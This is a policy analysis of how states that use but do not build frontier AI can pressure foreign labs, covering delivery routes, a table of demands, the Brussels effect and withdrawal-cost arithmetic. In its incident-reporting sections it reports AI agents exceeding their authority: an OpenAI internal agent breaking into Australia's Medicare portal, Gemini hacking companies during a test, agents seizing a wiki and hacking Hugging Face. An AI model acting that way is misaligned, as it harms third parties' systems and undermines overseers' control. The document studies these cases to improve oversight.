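# Regulatory leverage of states that use frontier AI but do not build it

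## States that use frontier AI but do not build it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that develop these models, called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nearly all labs are headquartered in the United States or China, but they have customers almost everywhere. In most countries, citizens, firms and ministries therefore use frontier models developed abroad. The practical question for their governments is what they can require of a foreign lab and why the lab would comply.

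Every leading AI model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to a capability score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. On a separate 100-point index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), five American models scored between 61 and 66 on 1 September 2026: three from Anthropic, one from OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took fourth place in October, three points behind the best American model. By 2 December Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66, and American and Chinese companies made most of the models that scored 40 or more, according to Eastmoney's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能 实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* (2026), which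 relays Korean reporting.

Money and hardware explain much of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, a sum that no coalition of other countries could approach. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) points to labs elsewhere, namely Mistral in France and Preferred Networks, Sakana and Rakuten in Japan, and Canada has Cohere, but none of these labs has a frontier model.

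A lab's home government, meaning the government of the country where the lab is based, can restrict the lab's exports or retaliate on the lab's behalf. No customer's government has these powers. The power to restrict exports affected foreign users in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two models.

### How a model reaches a country

There are five main routes, and whom a regulator can get hold of depends on the route.

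The most familiar form of use is the consumer app. When someone in Busan types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, the question goes to a data centre that may be on another continent. The lab may have no office, employee or server in Korea. A regulator can issue orders to the lab, for instance about the personal data it collects from Korean users. If the lab ignores them, the regulator has to turn to the app stores that list the service, the payment firms that collect the subscriptions and the network operators that carry the traffic.

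A programming interface, or API, lets a company's software send requests to a lab's model, and the company pays by the amount of text processed. API customers are mostly businesses, and many already answer to a domestic regulator. A financial supervisor, for example, can tell a bank what data it may send to an outside model and what records it must keep, without contacting the lab.

Labs also sell through cloud resellers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sometimes run the models in data centres inside the customer's country. A reseller with a local subsidiary, long contracts and expensive data centres has far more to lose from defying an order than a lab that reaches the country only through a website. Regulators can require the reseller to store data locally or stop offering a model, but they still have to ask the lab about training and safety tests, because the reseller does not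 know how the lab trained the model.

Many people use a frontier model without choosing one, because a manufacturer has built it into an office program, a phone, a car or a medical device. Product law applies to the companies that make, import or sell the finished product. These companies can contractually require the lab to meet the regulator's demands, and they can sometimes switch to a different model, which gives them leverage in negotiations.

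The last route is to download the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines without the developer's continuing permission. The developer cannot switch off, recall or repair copies already in circulation, so an order to the developer does not affect them, and the regulator has to deal with the firms that host or run the model. In Epoch AI's data, the strongest American models are mostly available only through an interface, while many of the strongest Chinese models can be downloaded. Downloadable models usually lag behind closed ones in ability. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

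The same model often reaches a state by several of these routes at once. A ministry that blocks a lab's app may still be using the lab's model through its office software.

### Which states count

A deployer state is a state whose people, firms and agencies use frontier models but which hosts few or no labs that build them. The term covers more countries than "AI middle powers". *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) uses that phrase for advanced economies with some niche or lever in a world that the great AI powers dominate. Leicht's shorthand for them is the G20 without the United States and China, which leaves out Singapore and most of the poorer countries whose citizens use the same apps. Deployer states share the dependence that Leicht describes in middle powers. They control neither the computing power nor the models, so their access depends on the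 foreign and trade policy of the countries that do.

The weak point in the definition is the word "hosts", and three cases put pressure on it.

The European Union is not a state, but it makes AI law for a single market of 27 countries. It is a deployer of frontier AI with a second-tier domestic supplier, Mistral, based in one of those countries. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scores about 135, roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. OpenAI's o3, released only a few weeks before the Mistral model, scores about 147. These figures are more than a year old, but later reporting gives little reason to think that the gap has closed. Brookings reports that Mistral still develops models but increasingly sells regional computing capacity, and that it depends on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's financing and customers.

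Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is based in London, and Epoch AI lists DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Gemini 3 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, so every frontier model is American only if DeepMind's models count as American. For most purposes they should, since Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. The London think tank Chatham House now regards Britain's failure to keep the company onshore as a major strategic loss. British law covers DeepMind's premises and staff, but it gives the British government no way to keep Gemini available if Google withdraws it or the US government orders Google to do so.

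South Korea, by contrast, has several capable labs under its own control. The Korean science ministry, cited by Brookings, counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese. In August 2026 Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) carried an assessment that Korea was a solid third in the world. That month four Korean models scored between 31 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 서 (2026), *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, when the American leaders were above 60. On 2 December the main Korean models scored 8 to 14, according to Eastmoney, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 66. The two sets of Korean scores come from different versions of the index, which presumably explains most of the fall in the score of SK Telecom's A.X-K2 from 35 to 9. On either version, the gap is large enough that a Korean firm would notice losing access to the best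 foreign models.

A state is a builder if its government could keep a frontier model running by ordering a company under its control to do so, and a deployer if it could not. The European Union and South Korea have AI companies under their control, but none with a frontier model. Many of the people who make a frontier model work in the United Kingdom, but the final decision is made in California or Washington. All three count as deployers, though each has more to bargain with than a country with no AI industry.

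### Leverage, authority and influence

Leverage is the ability to get a lab to do something it otherwise would not, by penalizing it or withholding a benefit.

Legal authority is the right to command. Any parliament can pass a law that binds every company whose AI its citizens use, but a lab with no property, staff or significant revenue in the country may ignore the law and lose nothing. Influence is persuasion with no penalty for refusing. A government's researchers may publish a good method for testing models, and a lab may adopt it because it is good, but nobody can stop the lab from dropping it the next year.

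A state can also have leverage without special legal authority. A health ministry choosing an AI supplier for its hospitals can require test results as a condition of the contract, even without an AI statute. Authority and leverage work best together, and the EU is the usual example. Brookings, though otherwise scathing about Europe's reliance on regulation, accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. Leverage also depends on what the state demands. A threat that would cost a lab $10 million may secure a concession that would cost it $1 million, but will not secure one that would cost it $100 million.

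These states have four sources of leverage. The first is market access, since a state can set conditions on a lab's sales to its people. The second is purchases and partnerships, where a government can offer or refuse its own contracts, data and cooperation. The third is a position in the supply chain, which a state may hold as the Netherlands does through ASML, identified by Chatham House as the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips. The fourth is joint action, in which several states make the same demand and the lab risks losing all their markets together.

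Three things limit this leverage. A lab will leave if complying costs it more than the market is worth. Its home government can also retaliate. Brookings thinks Washington could respond to even a cautious joint effort by other countries by setting licence conditions on advanced chips, applying pressure through security ties or using the legal framework behind its semiconductor tariffs. Finally, a company can move a planned data centre or research office to a neighbouring country with lighter rules.

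### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors and that the labs cannot do without, and in other kinds of memory. The country's large electronics, car and shipbuilding firms are also attractive customers. Whether Seoul should use its lead in memory to exert pressure is disputed. Chatham House advises countries to look for supply-chain niches that they can turn into leverage, while Brookings warns that using such positions to exert pressure would invite a confrontation. Of the three countries, Korea has gone furthest towards binding rules, with an AI Basic Act in force since January 2026. It also funds its own models through a programme that the government cut to three teams in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

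Japan has a bigger economy, and its assets are less concentrated. Its firms supply materials, wafers and production equipment to the chip industry, and its factories hold decades of operating data that developers of AI for robots would find hard to get elsewhere. Noetra, a new venture with 44 investors, aims to train Japanese models for robotics, but Brookings points out that its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors leaves it exposed to American export rules. Sakana, a Tokyo company, says its Fugu Ultra system matches the level of Anthropic's Mythos. Axios explains that the system uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts, so it does not reduce Japan's dependence on them. Chatham House classes Japan as a hedger, a country that combines foreign and domestic suppliers so that it can switch between them. Japan's rules are correspondingly light. The AI Promotion Act of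 2025 sets out principles and asks companies to cooperate, but contains no fines.

Singapore has about six million people, so losing its consumers would matter little to a lab, but it is a good place to work from. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks it with Switzerland as highest in the world for AI researchers and developers per head, and Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* lists it among the leading countries for AI use. Many technology companies run their Southeast Asian business from the city. The state funds SEA-LION, a family of open models for the region's languages, and Chatham House counts Singapore as a hedger too. Its government has preferred voluntary frameworks and testing tools to a general AI statute. Singapore's main asset is that companies choose to be there, so this approach suits it, and it has more to lose than Korea or Japan if investment goes elsewhere.

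## Deciding what to ask of a foreign lab

A government can ask a foreign lab for anything from a postal address to a say in how the lab trains its next model. Labs will agree to easy requests from almost any country and to burdensome ones from very few, so the first thing to consider is how much a request would burden the lab. It also matters whether the lab can comply in one country alone, because otherwise it has to change its product for everyone to satisfy one government.

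### Nine demands, from cheap to expensive

The ranking below is a judgement about a typical lab, and some cases will not fit it. For example, the damage to a lab's reputation from a content rule that required its chatbot to deny a massacre might outweigh the burden of a month of safety tests.

| Demand | What the lab must do | Can it comply in one country only? | How the state could check | Who already gets it |
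|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local contact | Appoint a person or firm to receive orders and answer for the lab | Yes | Write to the contact and see who replies | The EU; South Korea, from large foreign providers |
| Labels and notices | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; mark generated images and sound | Yes for notices; labs tend to build hidden watermarks into the product everywhere | Use the product | The EU, China and South Korea |
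| Local content limits | Refuse certain requests from users in the country | Yes, by filtering on location, though some users will disguise theirs | Send test requests from a local connection | China, from its own labs; several states, for some Grok images |
| Data protection | Justify collecting personal data, delete it on request, sometimes store it locally | Mostly, but a lab can't easily take one person's data out of a trained model | Audit the lab; follow up complaints | The EU |
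| Incident reports | Detect, record and report serious failures | Yes for the report; the monitoring behind it covers all the lab's work | Compare reports with what victims, journalists and whistleblowers reveal | The EU and California |
| Risk-management documents | Write down which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them | It has no reason to, since one document serves every country | Read the document; send auditors to see whether staff follow it | The EU and California |
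| Testing before release | Give outside testers an unreleased model and time to work on it | It can delay a launch in one country, but the findings concern the model everywhere | Run the tests | Britain and the United States, by agreement |
| Changes to the model | Retrain it or rebuild its safeguards | Rarely, beyond adding a local filter | Repeat the same tests before and after | Britain and the United States, when their testers find flaws that a lab agrees to fix |
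| Limits on development | Contain, cap or pause training and internal use | No | Inspect the lab's sites and records | The United States, by agreement |

Officials can check a contact address, a notice or a content filter remotely. Labs have also shown that they can limit changes to such features to one place. OpenAI has let business customers store data in South Korea, Japan and Singapore since 2025. When several governments objected in January 2026 to the sexualised images people were making with Grok, xAI blocked some kinds of image only where they were illegal.

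The more demanding the requirement, the more the state depends on the lab's own account. A ministry can read a risk-management document, but it can't tell from the document whether the lab's engineers do what it describes. Testing is a way round this, but even Britain, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the strongest government testing bodies, relies on the labs' goodwill to do it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law, including powers to get access to models, evidence of safety before release, and controls on training. A smaller state can borrow some of the British work. Australia's AI Safety Institute has an agreement with AISI, and the British technology ministry, DSIT, says AISI also shares its methods with research bodies in other major economies.

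No deployer state has by itself won a limit on development. The closest example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it and committed to four layers of controls and audits. All six have their headquarters in the United States, so their commitment was to their home government.

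### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules come to govern, without any treaty, products sold outside the EU. A company that has to meet the EU's standard for its European customers often finds it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere than to make two versions of its product.

Bradford's 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, gives five conditions for this:

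- The market is so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to make companies obey.
- The rule is stricter than the rules elsewhere, so that a company which follows it satisfies the looser ones too.
- The rule applies to something that won't move abroad to escape it. Consumers stay where they are, while capital moves. Bradford calls consumers an inelastic target.
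- The company can't cheaply split its product or its conduct by market, whether for legal, technical or economic reasons. Bradford's word for this is non-divisibility.

Bradford calls it a de facto effect when companies voluntarily apply a rule worldwide, and a de jure effect when other governments copy the rule into their own law. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of a European rule has a reason to lobby at home for a law that makes its domestic rivals bear it too. A deployer state benefits from a de facto effect without having to do anything, but it has no recourse if the lab stops applying the rule. If the state copies the rule into law, it has something to enforce, but it must find the staff to enforce it.

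A small market meets some of the five conditions but clearly fails on size. Singapore's consumers are an inelastic target, because nobody will leave the country to escape a labelling rule, but a data centre can move across the strait to Johor. A few dozen specialists with proper legal powers would give a small state a respectable regulator. A small state can also easily write strict rules into a statute, though a very strict rule in a small market is more likely to make a lab leave than to raise its standards everywhere.

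Non-divisibility helps the EU but works against a small state. A change to training costs the lab the same whichever government asks for it, and only a large market brings in enough revenue to justify the expense. A small state acting alone is therefore least able to win the demands that would most benefit the rest of the world. It has a better chance with demands that apply only within its borders, such as a local contact, and with demands the lab already meets for someone else, since sending Australia a copy of a document written for the EU costs almost nothing.

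In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's draft AI Act were likely to have both a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, and a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They thought the de facto effect was most likely among large American technology companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk, such as software for sorting job applicants. They wrote a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when general-purpose models were a minor part of the draft. The EU has since repeatedly delayed enforcement of the Act, so their main prediction has not been fairly tested.

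The evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns general-purpose models and is mixed. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of such models can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The three full signatories describe their tests and precautions in safety frameworks that cover their models wherever they sell them, which looks like a Brussels effect. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before any law required one, so the EU seems mostly to have written down what the leading labs were already doing.

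Meta, by contrast, split its product to avoid a market of 450 million people. Its terms for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025, denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal models, which take images as well as text. xAI's selective blocking of Grok images was a milder example. Labs apply a safety process worldwide when they had already chosen it or when a single version is plainly cheaper. Otherwise, they are willing to treat countries differently.

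It is easier to see when governments copy each other's laws, though the EU's are not always the model. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws taking effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027 shorten the ordinary limit to 72 hours and, as Fischer and Presta note, use essentially the same definition of an incident. A deployer state can copy the American text as easily as the European one, and an American lab will find it harder to call the result foreign meddling.

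### Incident reporting and the Medicare breach

Whether copying is enough depends on what the text says. Australia found this out in 2026 through Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

At about four or five in the morning of 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by a government agency, Services Australia, and took public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

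OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The company later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the company had identified three agencies besides Services Australia.

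The delay had three parts, each with a different remedy. About 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, 29 more before it wrote to anyone in Australia, and nine more before the news reached the top of the government.

A reporting deadline would address the 29-day delay. If a 72-hour limit had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August; California's 15-day limit would have given it until 27 August. Under the existing definitions, however, neither deadline would have applied. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the American state laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but its definition covers deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance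 adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. An intrusion that exposed no patient's records would probably fall outside the statutory definition.

To have helped Australia, a reporting duty would have had to cover unauthorised access to other people's systems, even if it did no damage. It would also have had to cover a lab's internal work, because nobody in Australia had bought or used this agent. The seven recommendations in GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, address both points by including near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. With those two changes and a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government nearly four weeks earlier than it did.

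A reporting deadline can't shorten the 54 days, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A deadline that starts at discovery can even make things worse by giving labs a reason not to look. The remedy is to require labs to keep records and monitor agents. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, making it easier to trace an agent to its owner, and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The government caused the last nine days of delay, and a staffed contact address for AI incidents would have removed most of them.

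Labs might do all this without a law, but their record in 2026 is poor. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted only after a Reuters story that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company supported a legal duty to report, since clear rules would spare it from making the decision alone, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, David Masters, was also open to such a duty. Their testimony is strong evidence that the requirement would not be too burdensome for labs to accept.

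The Australian government's response, announced on 10 November, includes plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider a new offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Existing computer-crime law fits these cases badly. The American statute, for example, requires proof that someone intended to gain unauthorised access, and when an agent acts by itself there may be no such person. Under the proposed offence, a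 court would look at the company's precautions instead.

Much of this is still only planned. The bill is due in 2027, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, without specifying a number of hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Until he answers or the bill is published, nobody can tell whether Australia has fixed the definition, which matters more than the size of the fine.

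The planned law may not bind every lab whose agents can reach Australian government portals. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the duties as applying to frontier developers "operating in Australia", which includes OpenAI but may exclude a lab that has never sold anything there. PM&C partly anticipates this problem by recommending that Australia encourage labs to set up research, training and safety work in the country, explicitly to gain leverage over them.

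### Can a deployer state affect how labs develop models?

Australia's planned requirements include security controls during development as well as reports, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The controls would apply to work that the labs do mostly in California. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that pursuing aims of this kind wastes effort and does harm. Leicht is addressing AI safety advocates in middle powers, but the argument applies equally to their governments.

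Leicht argues that foreign law can't constrain a lab where it matters, because a lab that finds a rule too burdensome will enlist the US administration against it. What the EU has gained so far is mainly transparency, and Leicht doubts that this adds much to what California's SB 53 provides. In Leicht's view, the time for such laws has passed in any case. The EU's data protection law spread because officials negotiated it before presidents and voters noticed it, whereas everyone is watching AI. Leicht also argues that a state that tries to regulate development uses its scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world, and that its safety advocates lose the trust of ministers who care about the national interest. Leicht would have those advocates work on what a middle power controls: defences against criminals who use AI, protection for workers whose income moves to American labs,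 and a sensible national strategy.

Leicht's claim about enforcement is the strongest of these, and so far nothing contradicts it for burdensome demands. No deployer state has used its law to force a lab to train a model differently. An EU case may test the claim. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal proceedings could begin that month. The claim is much weaker for demands that are easy to meet, because a lab has no reason to ask the White House for protection from a duty that its own executives have endorsed before a parliament.

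The Hugging Face incident also bears on the comparison with California. According to GovAI, state officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, though it may have done so out of prudence, since lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required a notification. Still, the European system produced a report to a regulator in the most prominent case so far, which is a modest gain and more than Leicht's comparison would suggest.

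Public attention has had one effect that Leicht doesn't allow for. The Australian government announced a regulator less than two months after learning of the breach, which it would hardly have done for a technical matter that nobody had heard of. But Leicht is mostly worried about attention in Washington, which has no Australian bill to object to yet.

The Medicare case most weakens the argument where it appeals to national interest. Leicht's advice depends on separating development, which happens abroad and out of reach, from use, which happens at home. The Medicare agent was in development when it broke into an Australian government system. Australian rules on the use of AI, however good, would not have applied to it, because no Australian was using it. Even on a narrow view of its national interest, Australia has as much reason to care about how OpenAI contains its agents during training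 as about who can read Australian government files.

The same case supports the positive half of Leicht's advice. The portal had a flaw that let the agent run instructions on the server without a password, and someone malicious could have found it first. Fixing it would have stopped intruders from any lab or country. PM&C therefore recommends retiring old technology and taking government systems off the open internet where possible. A ministry can do that and also demand incident reports, because the two use different staff and budgets. Leicht's point about scarce talent and credibility applies more to a small advocacy group than to a government.

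Disclosure duties and conditions of access may still affect development indirectly. For disclosure, the mechanism is fairly concrete. A lab that must report break-ins by its internal agents has to detect them, which means logging what the agents do during training and assigning people to read the logs. When it finds a break-in, it also has to explain to a regulator how it will prevent another. These requirements change how the lab runs training without specifying what it trains. Some evidence suggests that exposure has this effect. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon described new internal measures against rogue agents to the Australian parliament. But OpenAI was also under pressure over Hugging Face at the time, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to Australia.

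Conditions of access are a harder route for a small state. Leicht concedes that if a lab must change how it develops models to enter a vital market, the entry rule is in effect a rule on development. But while the EU and perhaps Japan are vital markets, Singapore and New Zealand are not. Several states might qualify if they made the request together. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht allows that labs would attract less ambitious investment if much of the world adopted rules that slowed the spread of AI, and that countries in the chip supply chain also have leverage. Leicht presents both measures as acts of desperation by states that AI has left behind. A shared rule on containing agents during training would be a much smaller request, and other countries besides Australia would have a reason to make it.

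## Estimating what a lab would accept before withdrawing

Above a certain cost of compliance, a lab does better by leaving the country than by meeting a demand. An official can estimate this withdrawal point with simple arithmetic. The inputs are rough because labs publish little about individual countries, but they are often good enough to distinguish a demand the lab will complain about but meet from one that will make it leave.

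### The lab's stake and the cost of a demand

The calculation starts with the lab's profit in the country, meaning its revenue there minus the costs it would save by leaving, such as local staff and sales commissions. This excludes the cost of training the next model, which is the same whether or not Koreans use it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. If OpenAI charged each country a share of all that spending, it would conclude that it should leave every one of them.

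Leaving also frees the computing power that served the country's users. The lab can sell it to other customers or use it for research, so the official has to subtract what it would earn there:

*stake = profit in the market − what the same computing power would earn elsewhere*

If the lab must pay for the computing power whether it stays or withdraws, that cost belongs in neither figure. Anthropic is roughly in this situation. It has promised cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars and owes much of that even if its customers use little computing power (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

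The cost of a demand has a local part and a foreign part, because other governments may ask for whatever one government has won:

*cost = local cost + (chance that other states copy the demand × cost of meeting it there)*

Giving in to one country's demand adds a foreign cost only to the extent that it makes other countries more likely to adopt the same rule. If Brazil was going to adopt the rule anyway, the lab saves nothing in Brazil by refusing Korea. The foreign cost is also close to zero if the lab already meets the demand in the EU or California. If the demand requires a change to the model itself, the lab can't confine the change to one country, so the whole cost counts as local.

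A lab subject to a state's rule can comply, leave the market, or stay and ignore the rule. If the state can credibly block the service, ignoring the rule also means losing the market, so the lab complies when doing so costs less than the market is worth to it. If the state can only impose a fine, the lab compares the cost of complying with the fine, discounted for the chance that the state never collects it. Raising the fine above the market's worth to the lab adds no pressure, because the lab would leave before paying it.

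### A worked example

Suppose a lab makes $120 million a year in some country and could earn $90 million using the same computing power elsewhere, so its stake is $30 million. All figures in this example are assumed, and the table gives them in millions of dollars a year. The state can credibly block the service in every case.

| Situation | Profit in the market | Earnings elsewhere | Stake | Cost of the demand | Lab's better choice |
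|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other state will copy the demand | 120 | 90 | 30 | 10 | Comply |
| 30% chance of copying, at a cost of 100 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 40 | Leave |
| The same, but a rival will take the customers | 120 | 90 | 55 | 40 | Comply |
| No copying, but a severe shortage of computing power | 120 | 115 | 5 | 10 | Leave |
| 30% chance of copying, with computing power to spare | 120 | 20 | 100 | 40 | Comply |

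The demand costs the lab $10 million locally, and the lab would accept it if no other jurisdiction copied it. A 30% chance of copying that costs the lab $100 million elsewhere adds $30 million to the expected cost, and the lab refuses. The lab breaks even at a 20% chance, where the total expected cost is $30 million. An official who can't estimate the chance of copying can at least consider whether it is plausibly above or below 20%.

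If the state fines the lab for noncompliance instead of blocking it, a $5 million fine would not get the lab to meet even the $10 million demand, because paying the fine is cheaper than complying. A $20 million fine would be enough. If the demand costs $40 million, no fine will work, because the lab can withdraw and lose only $30 million.

A lab that doesn't have enough computing power to serve all its customers loses little by dropping some. Anthropic was in this position for part of 2026. The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026) quotes the company's admission in April that growth was straining its infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million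 in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. A lab in that situation could leave a small market and rent less of its most expensive capacity, and an estimate of what it would accept before withdrawing should count the saving as money it could earn elsewhere.

This could reverse quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity. If demand falls short of that capacity, the machines freed by withdrawing from a country will earn little, and the lab's stake there will rise towards the whole profit. OpenAI may be closer to that point. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, makes "time-discounted revenue" its main goal, amid reports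 that its sales growth has stalled. The phrase presumably means that future sales count for less than present ones. A company with that goal and a stock market listing planned for 2027 would not want to announce that it had lost a country's business. In December 2026, OpenAI might therefore concede more than Anthropic to the same demand from the same state.

A lab has more to lose by withdrawing if a rival stays, because customers who switch may never come back. In the table, this adds $25 million in lost future sales, enough to change the lab's decision. AI labs do face this risk. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them with each new release. Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future business at the end of September, about two months of sales at October's pace.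 A rival adds this pressure only if it is willing to obey the rule and has spare computing power. A costly demand that applies equally to every lab may drive them all out, leaving no rival to take the customers.

### Whether the state's threat is credible

A lab will ask whether the government would really block its model, since much of the harm would fall on the government's own citizens. The threat is credible only if the country, after switching to its fallback, would lose less from the block than it would gain if the lab met its demand.

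Suppose, again with assumed figures, that the demand is worth $60 million a year to the state. Without the lab's model, the country's firms and households would lose $400 million a year, but other models would make up $350 million of that. The net loss would be $50 million, so the state would be better off carrying out its threat than dropping the demand. If the other models made up only $300 million, the net loss would be $100 million and the threat would be a bluff. Because the net loss is the difference between two large numbers, a modest improvement in the fallback can turn a bluff into a real threat.

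A country usually has more to lose from a lab's withdrawal than the lab does. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for help with work may gain several times that, while the lab loses only part of the $20 if it leaves. A small state therefore does badly when it and a lab threaten each other over an expensive demand. This imbalance matters less when the demand is cheap, because a lab has no reason to threaten withdrawal to avoid a cost of $1 million.

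A government may also carry out a threat that does it more harm than good, to make its next one believable, or an upcoming election may lead it to back down from a threat it could bear to carry out. The comparison is a starting point for judging the government's resolve, and a lab's local staff will know the politics too.

### How big the markets are

An official who wants to replace the assumed figures with real ones will find good counts of users, a few rankings of subscribers and almost nothing on revenue by country.

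South Korea has the best data. *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reports about 18 million monthly ChatGPT users in October, using data from the tracking service Mobile Index, which covers phone apps but not websites. Another tracker, WiseApp Retail, counted 23.45 million users of the ChatGPT app in April, according to Financial News' *One in Two People Use It"... Claude Rises Fast Amid ChatGPT's Dominance* (2026). The Mobile Index count rose by 44% in a year, although comparing it with WiseApp Retail's would suggest a fall between April and October. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that Korea had more paying subscribers than any country except the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Users Surpass 20 Million*, which does not give the number of subscribers.

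| Market | Users | Paying subscribers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 18.76 million a month for the ChatGPT app and about 2.1 million for Claude, October 2026 (최) | Second in the world for ChatGPT, June 2025 (Asia Business Daily) | No firm total |
| Japan | No firm count | No firm count | No firm total; SoftBank said in 2025 that its group would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products |
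| Singapore | Rankings only | No firm count | No firm total |
| India | 100 million a week for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2026 | No firm count | No firm total |
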